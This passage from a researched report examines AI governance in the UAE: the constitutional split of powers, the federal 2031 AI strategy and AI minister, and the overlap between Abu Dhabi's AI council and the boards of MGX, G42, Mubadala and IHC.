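# Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council and the UAE national AI strategy

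## Who holds power over AI in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, and two of its governments direct artificial intelligence (AI). The federal government has had a minister for AI since 2017, a national strategy that runs to 2031 and, since June 2026, a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC, or the council), which its ruler created in January 2024. Some of the council's members also run the companies that buy stakes in AI firms and build data centres. The ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the president of the federation, which is much of the reason it is hard to work out who decides what.

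### What is federal and what belongs to an emirate

The seven emirates are Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah. Their constitution dates from 1971 and was provisional until 1996. Simmons, in an account of the country's federal arrangements, describes it as a compromise between emirates that wanted a centralised federation and emirates that wanted to keep their autonomy. Sheikh Zayed of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's founder, favoured centralisation, while Sheikh Rashid of Dubai favoured autonomy. The roles look almost reversed on AI, since Abu Dhabi has set up its own council and the federal AI minister answers to a prime minister who rules Dubai.

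*The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, in UAE Legislation's official English text, divides powers between the federation and the emirates. Under Article 120, the federation alone makes and carries out policy on foreign affairs, defence, security, currency, education, public health, electricity and telecommunications. Under Article 121, it alone writes the main laws on other subjects, including banking, company law, labour relations, copyright and the civil and penal codes. Everything else stays with the emirates. Neither list in the 1971 text mentions AI, so federal lawmakers have to legislate on AI through listed subjects, such as telecommunications or copyright.

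Federal authorities cannot easily draw on the emirates' wealth. Article 23 of the constitution makes each emirate's natural resources and wealth the public property of that emirate, so Abu Dhabi owns its oil income and the wealth funds it has built from that income. The federal budget depends partly on contributions from the emirates. An emirate can use its own funds and its own law to found an investment company, or a council to steer one.

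The legal form of a measure therefore matters, because a federal law must go through several bodies. The Cabinet drafts it and sends it to the Federal National Council, a forty-member assembly that can amend or reject the draft but cannot stop it, since the president may still issue the law once the rulers have ratified it. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. On substantive matters, five of them must agree, including the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The president then signs the law, which binds all seven emirates.

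A Cabinet decision is quicker to make but weaker. Ministers decide by majority vote, and they may issue regulations to carry out federal laws but not to amend them. They also oversee the federal government's general policy, which covers national strategies. A national strategy can set tasks for ministries, but it gives the Cabinet no say over how Abu Dhabi invests its own wealth.

The ruler of Abu Dhabi issues the emirate's laws without needing approval from the federal Cabinet or the other six rulers. These laws apply only in Abu Dhabi, and any part that conflicts with federal law is void. In practice Abu Dhabi is well protected against this, because the Supreme Council cannot approve a federal law without Abu Dhabi's vote.

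Mohamed bin Zayed issued the law creating the council on 22 January 2024 and appointed its chairman and members in a separate resolution, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024). He is president of the whole country, but he created the council as ruler of Abu Dhabi. Setting up a federal body by federal law would have required the consent of Dubai's ruler and at least three other rulers.

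### The office-holders

In Arabic names, *bin* means "son of". Mohamed bin Zayed and Tahnoon bin Zayed are sons of Sheikh Zayed, and Khaled bin Mohamed is Mohamed bin Zayed's son. Mohammed bin Rashid belongs to a different family, the Al Maktoum of Dubai.

Mohamed bin Zayed has been president since May 2022. The constitution requires only that the rulers elect one of themselves, but by convention they choose the ruler of Abu Dhabi. The president appoints the prime minister with the rulers' approval, and the other ministers on the prime minister's proposal.

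Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, has been prime minister since 2006 and is also vice president. He chairs the Cabinet and oversees federal AI policy. Ata (2026) reported in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* that he launched the federal authority.

Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs the council, holds the most posts of the five men, in both the federal government and Abu Dhabi's. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* reports that a federal decree made him National Security Adviser in 2016 and an Emiri decree (one issued by the ruler of an emirate) made him deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He still held both offices when the emir of Qatar received him in mid-November 2026, according to Gulf Times' *HH the Amir receives Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi* (2026).

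Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed's business chairmanships matter as much here as his offices of state. Gulf Business' profile *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* lists him as chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA, a sovereign wealth fund with about $1 trillion in assets), MGX, G42, International Holding Company (IHC), Royal Group, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the holding company ADQ. The magazine credits him with "direct control" over more than $1.4 trillion. The list doesn't support so strong a claim, because a chairman presides over a board and the list doesn't show how each board makes its decisions.

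The list is also out of date, because ADQ is now a subsidiary of L'imad, another of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors, according to MEED's *L'imad inches closer towards AD Ports full ownership* (2026). Khaled bin Mohamed chairs L'imad's board, according to a July report, Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس إدارة "لِعماد* (2026). Older profiles that put ADQ under Tahnoon predate this change.

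Article 62 of the constitution bars the prime minister, his deputies and all ministers from any professional, commercial or financial activity while in office. It does not name the National Security Adviser or the deputy ruler of an emirate, so it does not appear to stop them from combining public and commercial posts.

Khaled bin Mohamed is crown prince of Abu Dhabi and his father's designated successor there. He chairs the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, and is vice-chairman of the AI council. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he led the first Executive Council meeting to use an agentic AI platform (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Much of what the AI council wants done inside Abu Dhabi's government departments would have to go through the Executive Council.

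Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the AI minister since 2017, and his title has also covered the digital economy and remote work since July 2020, according to his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. Since 2023 he has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office, which puts him close to Mohammed bin Rashid. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *阿联酋成立人工智能与数据管理局，“90后”AI部长领导* (2026) that he now also leads the federal AI and data authority.

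His posts outside the federal government are mostly in Dubai, where he is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation and chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. In Abu Dhabi, the biography lists him on the advisory board of the emirate's AI university but not as a member of the council. He chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, a UAE body with a name similar to that of Abu Dhabi's council.

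### The companies

The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns Mubadala, a sovereign investment company that invests the emirate's public wealth. Mubadala's managing director and group chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is also the council's secretary general.

G42 is an AI group that builds data centres and sells AI and cloud computing services. Reddy (2025), in *Tahnoon bin Zayed features in TIME100 AI 2025 list*, quotes *Time* magazine's description of its "global portfolio of AI supercomputers", which G42 assembled through partnerships with Microsoft and the American chip maker Cerebras. Peng Xiao is group chief executive and Tahnoon is chairman. G42 is private, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, but it is not distant from the state, because Tahnoon is also the country's National Security Adviser.

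MGX is an investment company for AI and related technology, launched in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. It buys stakes in firms ranging from chip makers and data centre operators to developers of AI models and applications (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s 2nd board meeting of 2025*, 2025). Its holdings include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. MGX is unlisted, and "state-backed" describes it better than "state-owned" or "private" because Mubadala is a state investor and G42 is a private company.

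IHC is a conglomerate whose shares trade on Abu Dhabi's stock exchange. It owns businesses in many unrelated fields, and AI is only one of them. Tahnoon has chaired it since April 2020, according to the *Our leadership* page on IHC's website. Because it is listed, it has outside shareholders and must publish accounts, which makes it easier to follow than G42 or MGX.

### The evidence and its limits

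Four kinds of evidence bear on how these people and companies work together, and each is good for something different.

Official texts are the most plentiful sources, and include laws, strategies, biographies and the reports that the state news agency, WAM, issues after meetings. They are a reliable guide to what a government intends, or wants others to think it intends. WAM's report on the council's meeting of 6 October 2026, which Al Bayan printed as *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع* (2026), described the council as Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research. It also repeated the emirate's aim of having the first government in the world to rely fully on AI, by 2027. It does not explain how to measure this, and it records no decision, vote or disagreement. Newspapers in the UAE often print WAM's text unchanged, so the same account in three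 papers may be a single source.

Lists of appointments and attendance are more concrete, and they establish who could coordinate. ADIA's board met in late November 2026, and Al Bayan published WAM's account of the meeting as *توسيع الذكاء الاصطناعي في أعمال «أبوظبي للاستثمار»* (2026). Together with the October report, it shows that at least four men attended both meetings: Tahnoon, Khaled, Ahmed Mubarak Al Mazrouei and Jassem Al Zaabi. They had the opportunity to fit the fund's plans to the council's, but an attendance list cannot show whether they did. Such lists also go out of date quickly, as ADQ's move to L'imad illustrates.

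Deals and buildings are evidence of how people have used their power. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX's board met in May 2026 and reviewed the company's part in leading OpenAI's latest funding round, the fifth time MGX had added to its stake. Five additions show a settled policy towards OpenAI, but they don't show whether the council asked for the purchases or MGX's managers simply liked the price. Companies also announce data centres years before they switch them on, so the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 gigawatts of power, has to be judged by the part that is running.

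The last kind is press reporting from unnamed sources. Without it, little would be known about how decisions are reached, because the constitution requires the Supreme Council and the Cabinet to deliberate in private, and G42 and MGX do not have the disclosure duties of a listed company. Reporters usually have to rely on unnamed people to learn what officials said about a chip purchase or the American export licence it needs. Readers cannot judge how much such a person knew or what they wanted from the story. Two newspapers may also be relying on the same person, in which case the second report does not confirm the first. Such a report deserves more weight once a signed contract, a licence or a published list of appointments matches it.

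## Federal documents: the AI minister and the 2031 strategy

### From the 2017 announcement to the 2031 plan

The federal government announced an AI strategy in October 2017. A few days later, Prime Minister Mohammed bin Rashid made Omar Sultan Al Olama, then 27, minister of state for AI in a cabinet reshuffle. Al Olama was already deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office and managing director of the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. The prime minister also announced a portfolio for advanced skills in the reshuffle, and predicted that technology would make half of existing jobs redundant within ten years.

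Al Olama's job grew in 2020 to cover the digital economy and remote work. In 2023 he took charge of the Prime Minister's Office and became director general of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office, according to the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*. The Dubai post ties him to the emirate's next ruler as well as its current one.

Two documents with nearly the same name are easy to confuse. The first, announced in 2017 and summarised in the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set broad aims, such as better government performance and first place in AI investment. It served UAE Centennial 2071, a plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by 2071. The Cabinet approved the second, the 2031 strategy, in 2019 with eight objectives. Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy* gave it a ten-year label, although 2031 was twelve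 years away. The OECD's *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, dates the strategy from 2017, which is correct only for the earlier announcement.

Most of the published text also predates the Cabinet's approval. In his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, Al Olama writes that the government announced key elements in February 2018 and that his team then added detail. The text refers to the 2019 summit as a future event, so most of it was probably written in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. None of the eight objectives is to build giant data centres or to buy stakes in foreign AI companies, which are now central to G42's and MGX's work.

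### Eight objectives and two targets

Al Olama's AI Office runs many of the strategy's programmes, and he also chairs the federal Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which oversees them. The council has representatives from all seven emirates. As of December 2025, the OECD recorded that nobody had evaluated the strategy.

| Objective | What the government plans | Who is responsible | Measurable target |
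|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | A "UAI" brand, a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies, and international conferences | Nobody by name | None |
| 2. Make priority sectors more competitive | Pilot projects in energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity, with public money or help in finding partners | The government as a whole; the AI Office for some pilots | None for the pilots, only an estimate of potential gains |
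| 3. Develop a "fertile ecosystem" | A network of experts, a start-up accelerator, incentives for foreign firms and export help for local ones | The AI Office for the accelerator | None |
| 4. Adopt AI in government services | A national challenge programme and a search for places to use AI in government | The AI and Blockchain Council for the search | None |
| 5. Attract and train talent | Free public courses, training for students, officials and professionals, and career advice | Mainly the AI Office; the higher education minister for career data | Train a third of graduates in science and engineering subjects each year (2,000 students) and all senior officials |
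| 6. Bring in research capability | A survey of research capacity, a virtual AI institute, visits by "key thinkers" and an open library | The AI Office for most of it | None |
| 7. Provide data and infrastructure | A data-sharing programme with a common standard, and a secure system to hold the data | Nobody by name | None |
| 8. Ensure strong governance and regulation | A review of national rules on data, ethics and cybersecurity, and an intergovernmental panel on AI | The AI and Blockchain Council for the review; the AI Office for the panel | None |

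Both measurable targets fall under objective 5. Neither has an end date, but progress would be easy to check if the government published the number of graduates and officials it trains each year.

Elsewhere, the 2031 strategy gives figures that could have been used to set targets, but sets none. It reports that the UAE had released 537 public datasets, compared with 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada, and ranked 35th in the world for investment in research and development. It could easily have included a goal such as 5,000 datasets by 2025. Much of the wording is also tentative, saying that the government "could" fund AI research and "could" set up the challenge programme.

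Even the strategy's main goal varies. In Al Olama's foreword, the goal is for the UAE to become one of the leading nations in AI by 2031, while in the executive summary it is to become *the* world leader. The strategy includes no ranking by which to judge either.

### Where the AED 335 billion comes from

The strategy's best-known figure comes from its foreword, where Al Olama promises up to AED 335 billion in extra growth, about $91 billion at the dirham's fixed exchange rate.

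The strategy team made the estimate itself, using output by industry from the UAE's national accounts and a review of what AI could already do. It calculated how much more each industry would produce if it automated as much as existing technology allowed. The total was AED 335 billion, a 26% increase. Services and trade accounted for AED 136 billion, resources and utilities for AED 91 billion, and logistics for AED 19 billion.

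The number was originally a rather theoretical upper limit, because no industry automates everything it can. The calculation compares the economy of the time with the same economy fully automated, and it doesn't specify a date. The sum is associated with 2031 only because the foreword places it next to that year.

The strategy also quotes an estimate from the consultancy PwC that AI would add AED 353 billion to gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. It calls the similarity to the government's own figure "almost a coincidence", so the two estimates do not confirm each other. As a share of GDP, the government's estimate is nearly twice as large, at 26% compared with PwC's 13.6%. The government's percentage implies a GDP of about AED 1.3 trillion, while PwC's implies about AED 2.6 trillion in 2030.

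Taken literally, the promise of "up to" AED 335 billion would be met by almost any gain, even AED 1 billion. Total growth would be a poor test, because an economy that grows by just under 2% a year from 2019 to 2031 ends up 26% larger, and population growth or oil could do that without any AI. A fair test would fix a base year, remove inflation and compare output in 2031 with an estimate of what the UAE would have produced without AI. The strategy doesn't set up such a test, so there is no way to tell whether the government has met the figure.

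### The charter and the law

In 2024 the government added *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out twelve principles, including safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight, fair treatment by algorithms and equal access to the technology. Some would be demanding if they were enforced. Under the safety principle, for instance, the government "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks".

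The charter encourages compliance but does not require it. It sets no penalty and names no body to enforce it. Its last principle is to comply with treaties and existing law, and any legal obligations come from those texts.

Some of those texts bind AI developers, mostly through rules that are not specific to AI. The 2021 federal data protection law applies to an AI company that handles personal data much as it applies to a retailer. Copyright and criminal law also apply. None of the federal AI documents (the strategy, the charter and a later foreign-policy paper) requires a developer to test a model before release or to report an accident.

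That later paper, which the Cabinet approved in October 2024, sets out the country's official international position on AI. Al Olama's office drafted it with the office of the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024). Its six principles are advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. The UAE Government's *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites two things as evidence of the country's commitment to safety. They are its Cybersecurity Council and its membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a set of countries that support voluntary AI guidelines drawn up by the G7. The Cabinet speaks for all seven emirates in this paper because foreign affairs are a federal power.

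### The federal authority and the plan for AI agents

The federal authority that Al Olama has led since June 2026 could turn some of this into law. Ata reported that it takes over the work of the AI Office, the Emirates Data Office, and the information and digital government arm of the federal telecoms regulator. It reports directly to the Cabinet, and its tasks include drafting legislation on AI and data, running government data platforms and designing digital services.

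The merger gives Al Olama staff and systems that a small ministerial office lacked. It also makes him responsible for both promoting AI and protecting personal data. If a government service needed data that the privacy rules protected, the same authority would have to argue both for using the data and for protecting it.

The authority must also ensure "alignment" between federal entities and the emirates' own governments. Ata's account mentions no power to overrule an emirate. The authority can propose common data standards, coordinate policy and draft laws within the federation's powers. It cannot give Abu Dhabi's AI council orders about the emirate's investments, so alignment there depends on Abu Dhabi's agreement.

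The authority's most pressing task is to bring AI agents into federal services. In July 2026 Al Olama told a United Nations meeting that the UAE had committed to using agentic AI in 50% of government operations within two years, and was the first country to do so, according to Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). He also presented an AI system meant to speed up the drafting of laws. The 50% target is unclear in the same way as the AED 335 billion figure, because he did not define an operation. It could mean half of all transactions, departments or working hours, which are very different targets. A department that automates parking fines could quickly reach half its transactions without changing most of its staff's work.

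Gulf News, which published Ata's report, also covered the accompanying launch of the country's largest government training programme, for 80,000 federal employees. The government has reason to take training seriously, because the 2031 strategy cites an estimate that automation could affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative work, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. Roughly 70% of Emiratis work in the public sector. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reported that Al Olama warned a Dubai conference in October 2026 of disruption in both the public and private sectors.

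There is less information about results than about plans. The report of Al Olama's July address includes the 50% target but not the number of services already using agents. In September he described the UAE as still developing an advanced global model of AI, in an Al Bayan report on how the country was sharing its experience of agents in government. A useful progress report would include the number of services agents now handle, their error rate, and how often officials have to step in.

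### Al Olama on the risks of AI

Al Olama spoke at that UN meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on behalf of the president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He argued that technology must serve "the many … not just the few" and that AI could otherwise become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of power. He also called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial mechanisms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* that Al Olama wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure.

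The state news agency's version, which Aletihad printed, leaves out the minister's remarks about tyranny and judges. In it, he asks governments to move from regulation to the "governance of impact and outcomes", which seems to mean judging AI by its effects rather than writing rules for individual models. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but they give different impressions of him.

Federal texts support part of what he said in Geneva. The charter includes equal access, and the 2031 strategy had already proposed an international panel to help make future regulation more enforceable. The judicial part of his remarks has no domestic counterpart, since neither document gives a court or an independent regulator a specific role over AI developers.

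In September the minister spoke at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. The war in the region had destroyed data centres in the UAE, and he announced that the country would change its requirements for them and stop promoting their locations. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also set out red lines for AI, a term that normally means uses a government will not allow whatever the benefit. The charter has principles but no list of banned uses, so his red lines have no legal force unless a law also contains them.

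He spoke most directly about regulation in an October CNBC interview, which Al Bayan summarised. He said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop, and described its position as "cautious optimism". He thought that after recent leaks and security breaches at AI companies, people were exaggerating what AI systems could do, and he rejected doom scenarios. He also objected to the companies calling themselves "labs", arguing that the word makes them sound like non-profit institutions working for the public good when they are businesses that should answer for what they do. He added that the UAE already had rules that were proactive without being restrictive.

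Judging by the federal AI texts, that last claim is half right. They came early and restrict very little. Accountability is harder to find in them because the charter doesn't specify who can hold a company to account.

A few days later he argued that AI must earn trust, through accountability and oversight matched to the risk, before it gains broader decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). The principle is sensible, but it fits poorly with the plan for agents. If systems have to earn their powers, the pace should depend on how well they perform, but the government has fixed the share of operations and the deadline in advance. The two could be reconciled if officials started with low-risk tasks and were free to miss the deadline.

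He took a firmer line on weapons, saying in mid-October that major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). In November, governments at UN talks agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the outcome (Arab News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Defence is a federal power, so the UAE could adopt its own limits without waiting for larger countries. Neither the charter nor the 2024 foreign-policy paper includes a principle on weapons.

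#### Light regulation and its critics

Al Olama has argued for light regulation for years, often using historical examples. In 2023 he told an audience that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press after calligraphers complained to the sultan, and that the Middle East lost 200 years (Fortune, 2023). Historians dispute how far the ban went, but the details don't affect his broader point that people threatened by a technology will ask for rules against it, and that the harm from granting them can take generations to show.

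At Davos in 2024 he added that officials should understand AI before they regulate it and that no country can regulate it alone, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. The 2031 strategy applies this idea by having the government test rules in pilot projects before adopting them widely. The approach suits a small country that imports much of its AI, because a strict Emirati law would do little to change how American companies build their models and might keep those models out.

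An independent UN scientific panel warned in mid-2026 that AI was outpacing both science and governments and could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person behind it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. If the panel is right, a government that waits until it understands AI will always be regulating an earlier generation of it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Geneva meeting that no child should be "a guinea pig for unregulated AI" and proposed mandatory safety testing, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Neither he nor the panel was criticising the UAE in particular. But mandatory testing is much less restrictive than the Ottoman ban on the printing press, so that example is not an argument against it.

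Al Olama has sometimes sounded closer to the critics. The National headlined a 2023 interview with him *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023), and a year later it reported that he was stressing the need for proactive regulation in *AI will get out of hand without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (2024). His tone had changed by October 2026. The two views could still be consistent if "proactive" meant early, narrow rules that somebody enforces. Since June he has led the authority responsible for drafting such rules.

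## Laws and board lists: Abu Dhabi's AI council and its ties to IHC, G42 and MGX

The council is responsible for Abu Dhabi's own AI investments, which the federal authority can't direct. Its remit is much more about investing and building than regulating.

### What the law gives the council

The council develops and implements policies and strategies on research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement of the law of 22 January 2024. The announcement links this work to the "post-hydrocarbon economy", the economy Abu Dhabi will depend on once oil matters less.

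*Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists the council's powers in more detail. The council draws up plans for financing, investment and research with local and foreign partners. It chooses investment priorities and the mechanisms for research and development. It can also start and carry out investment and research projects and develop the digital infrastructure they need, whereas an advisory council can only propose plans for a ministry to adopt.

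Digital Policy Alert mistakenly labels the law "national", although it applies only in Abu Dhabi.

The law's full text is probably public in Arabic. Arab Lawyers Network's *إحصائية النشاط التشريعي لدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة خلال العام 2024* (2024), a legal database's catalogue of the year's legislation based on official gazettes and government websites, lists it as Law No. 3 of 2024. Abu Dhabi publishes the ruler's new laws in a monthly gazette, according to Abu Dhabi Government's *Policies and Legislations*. The February 2024 issue doesn't contain the law, so the January issue is the most likely place to find it. The government's English gazette page still stopped at 2023 in December 2025, so people who read only English have less information.

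None of the published summaries mentions a duty to oversee safety, or a duty for members to disclose their interests or recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a stake. This is weak evidence that the council has no disclosure or recusal rules, because announcements often leave out procedural clauses. It is better evidence that the council has no duty to oversee AI safety, because such a duty would be a main function, and the announcement described the council's main functions.

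By February 2025, descriptions of the council's work included the word "regulating". The law firm Akin used it in *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), but applied it to "policies and strategies" rather than to companies or models. WAM gave a clearer description in October 2026, reporting that the council sets the frameworks and priorities that govern investment, research and development.

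### From six members to eleven

The ruler has changed the council's membership twice, adding people each time.

| Date of the ruler's decision | Members | People added |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | 6 | Tahnoon bin Zayed (chairman), Khaled bin Mohamed (vice-chairman), Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi, Faisal Al Bannai, Peng Xiao |
| 12 February 2025 | 9 | Ahmed Mubarak Al Mazrouei, Sultan Al Jaber, Mohamed Hassan Al Suwaidi |
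| 23 October 2025 | 11 | Humaid Obaid Abushibs, Ahmed Tamim Al Kuttab |

The February names come from the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues a resolution*, and the office published the October list under almost the same title. The October date is the date of the announcement, as reported in The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). Despite the word "reconstitutes", nobody lost a seat, as Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* pointed out. EnterpriseAM presented Peng Xiao and Al Bannai as new members in February 2025, although both had been on the council from the start.

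The council's original six members were the two sheikhs, the heads of Mubadala and G42, the chairman of the emirate's finance department (Al Zaabi) and the secretary-general of its research council (Al Bannai). Between them, they could fund a project, staff it with researchers and build it.

Al Olama appears on none of the three lists. Since nobody has left the council, he has almost certainly never been a member. The ruler seems to have picked people who run Abu Dhabi's institutions, and Al Olama's main posts are federal or in Dubai. This is a more likely explanation than a bar on federal ministers, because Al Jaber was federal minister of industry and advanced technology when he joined.

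All eleven members attended the meeting of 6 October 2026, Al Bayan reported. They reviewed progress on the UAE-US AI campus, efforts to expand AI research, the training and recruitment of specialists, support for open-source models, and the plan for a government that relies fully on AI by 2027; safety was not among the reported items. Tahnoon told them that Abu Dhabi wanted to help develop the technology as well as adopt it, and that investment, research and foreign partnerships should build a scientific base in the emirate.

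The secretary-general of the Executive Council, Saif Saeed Ghobash, also attended, although he is not a member of the AI council. Middle East AI News had guessed a year earlier that the ruler enlarged the AI council partly to keep its policy in line with the 2027 plan. The agenda and Ghobash's presence fit that guess.

WAM describes the council as Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research, which goes further than the 2024 announcement did. This can't be literally true, because the ruler appoints the members and can rewrite the law. It probably means that no department or state company in Abu Dhabi outranks the council on AI. It is still unclear whether MGX needs the council's approval before it buys a stake in a company or only has to follow the council's general priorities.

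### The older research council

Abu Dhabi also has an Advanced Technology Research Council, which is easy to confuse with the AI council but is four years older. Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020) lists the research council's founding law, No. 14 of 2020. The research council oversees state research, including the Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon family of open AI models that anyone can download and run.

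The chairman of the Executive Council appointed the research council's first board and secretary-general, while the ruler chose the members of the AI council. Middle East AI News wrote that the new council "arguably" moved technology policy closer to the ruler and the Executive Council. Formally, it did move policy closer to the ruler, but the change may have been small in practice because the chairman of the Executive Council in 2020 was Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince and now ruler.

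The AI council did not replace the research council. The 2024 law neither amended nor repealed an earlier one, according to the Arab Lawyers Network's catalogue, and both councils met in October 2026. Al Bannai is secretary-general of the research council and a member of the AI council, so he was the obvious person to report on Falcon when the AI council discussed open-source models that month.

Al Olama attended the research council's meeting, which Al Bayan reported on 12 October. The guest of honour was Hamdan bin Mohammed, crown prince of Dubai and federal defence minister. Staff showed them software from Tactica AI that combines data from many sources into a live picture and recommends decisions to people working in defence, security and emergencies. So the AI minister has dealings with Abu Dhabi's technology bodies, even though he has no seat on the one that sets investment priorities.

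Tactica uses technology from the Technology Innovation Institute, and its co-founder Chouki Kasmi is also the institute's chief innovation officer. Evidently, people outside the circle around G42 and MGX also hold public and company posts at the same time.

### How the council is tied to the companies

The council announced on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after the ruler created it, that it was setting up MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as "foundational partners", according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This is the strongest documented link between the council and any company, because it comes from the council's own announcement rather than from comparing lists of names.

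Half of the council's six members also held senior posts at the two founding partners of the company it was announcing. Al Mubarak ran Mubadala, Peng Xiao ran G42 and Tahnoon chaired G42.

| Company | Founders or owners | Council members with a post there |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | The emirate of Abu Dhabi | Al Mubarak (managing director and group chief executive) |
| G42 | Private shareholders and investors | Tahnoon (chairman), Peng Xiao (group chief executive) |
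| MGX | Mubadala and G42 as founding partners | Tahnoon (chairman); Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao at the October 2026 board meeting |
| IHC | Shareholders on Abu Dhabi's stock exchange | Tahnoon (chairman) |

A "foundational partner" may not be an equal owner, and the embassy's announcement doesn't say how much Mubadala and G42 each contributed or what share each received. The shares matter because Mubadala's part of any gain would belong to the emirate, while G42's would belong to G42 and, through it, to its shareholders. If Mubadala held 90% of MGX, the company would be close to a public fund, but if it held 30%, most of the profit would go to other owners.

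MGX may have other investors. Al Bayan reported that MGX's board, at its October 2026 meeting, discussed using some existing holdings to give investors cash at an early stage. Al Bayan did not name those investors.

The same report lists Tahnoon as chairing the meeting and Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman as attending. Four of the five, all but Edelman, are on the council. The count may be four out of six, because the report also quotes Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, MGX's managing director and chief executive, without listing him as present, and managing directors usually sit on the board.

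Nearly all of MGX's board members also sit on the council, but the overlap is a smaller share of the council's membership. Four of the council's eleven members were at the MGX meeting.

Tahnoon and Peng Xiao, both council members, hold the two most senior posts at G42, and Tahnoon also sits on IHC's board. Other council members may have seats on either board, so the overlap is at least two people at G42 and one at IHC.

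#### Where IHC fits

Unlike G42, IHC is not a founding partner of MGX, and neither the announcement of the council's law nor the announcement of MGX gives it a role. IHC's only documented tie to the council may be its chairman.

This tie is weaker than MGX's but still matters, because Tahnoon hears about the council's plans before they are public and also chairs a conglomerate that could act on them. If the council decided to favour a new data centre site, for example, an IHC business that supplied construction or power could gain from hearing early. Nothing in the lists suggests that this has happened. But IHC has outside shareholders, and people trading its shares might know less about government plans than its chairman does. MGX is unlisted, so it doesn't have this problem in the same form.

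IHC, G42 and MGX are connected to the council in different ways, so it would be wrong to describe them as its three arms. MGX has a founding tie to it, and G42's chief executive has had a seat from the beginning. IHC's only link to the council may be that it is another of Tahnoon's companies.

#### What the lists can't settle

The overlap is compatible with at least three accounts of how decisions are made, and the membership lists alone can't show which is right. The council might set a direction that the companies follow. The company heads might bring their own plans to the council and get official backing for them. Or Tahnoon might settle the important questions himself, with the council and the boards mostly confirming his decisions.

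Other evidence could distinguish between these accounts. A purchase by MGX outside the council's stated priorities would count against the first. Minutes showing that the council rejected a proposal from G42 would count against the second, and a vote that went against Tahnoon would count heavily against the third. WAM's October reports contain no such evidence.

### Setting priorities and profiting from them

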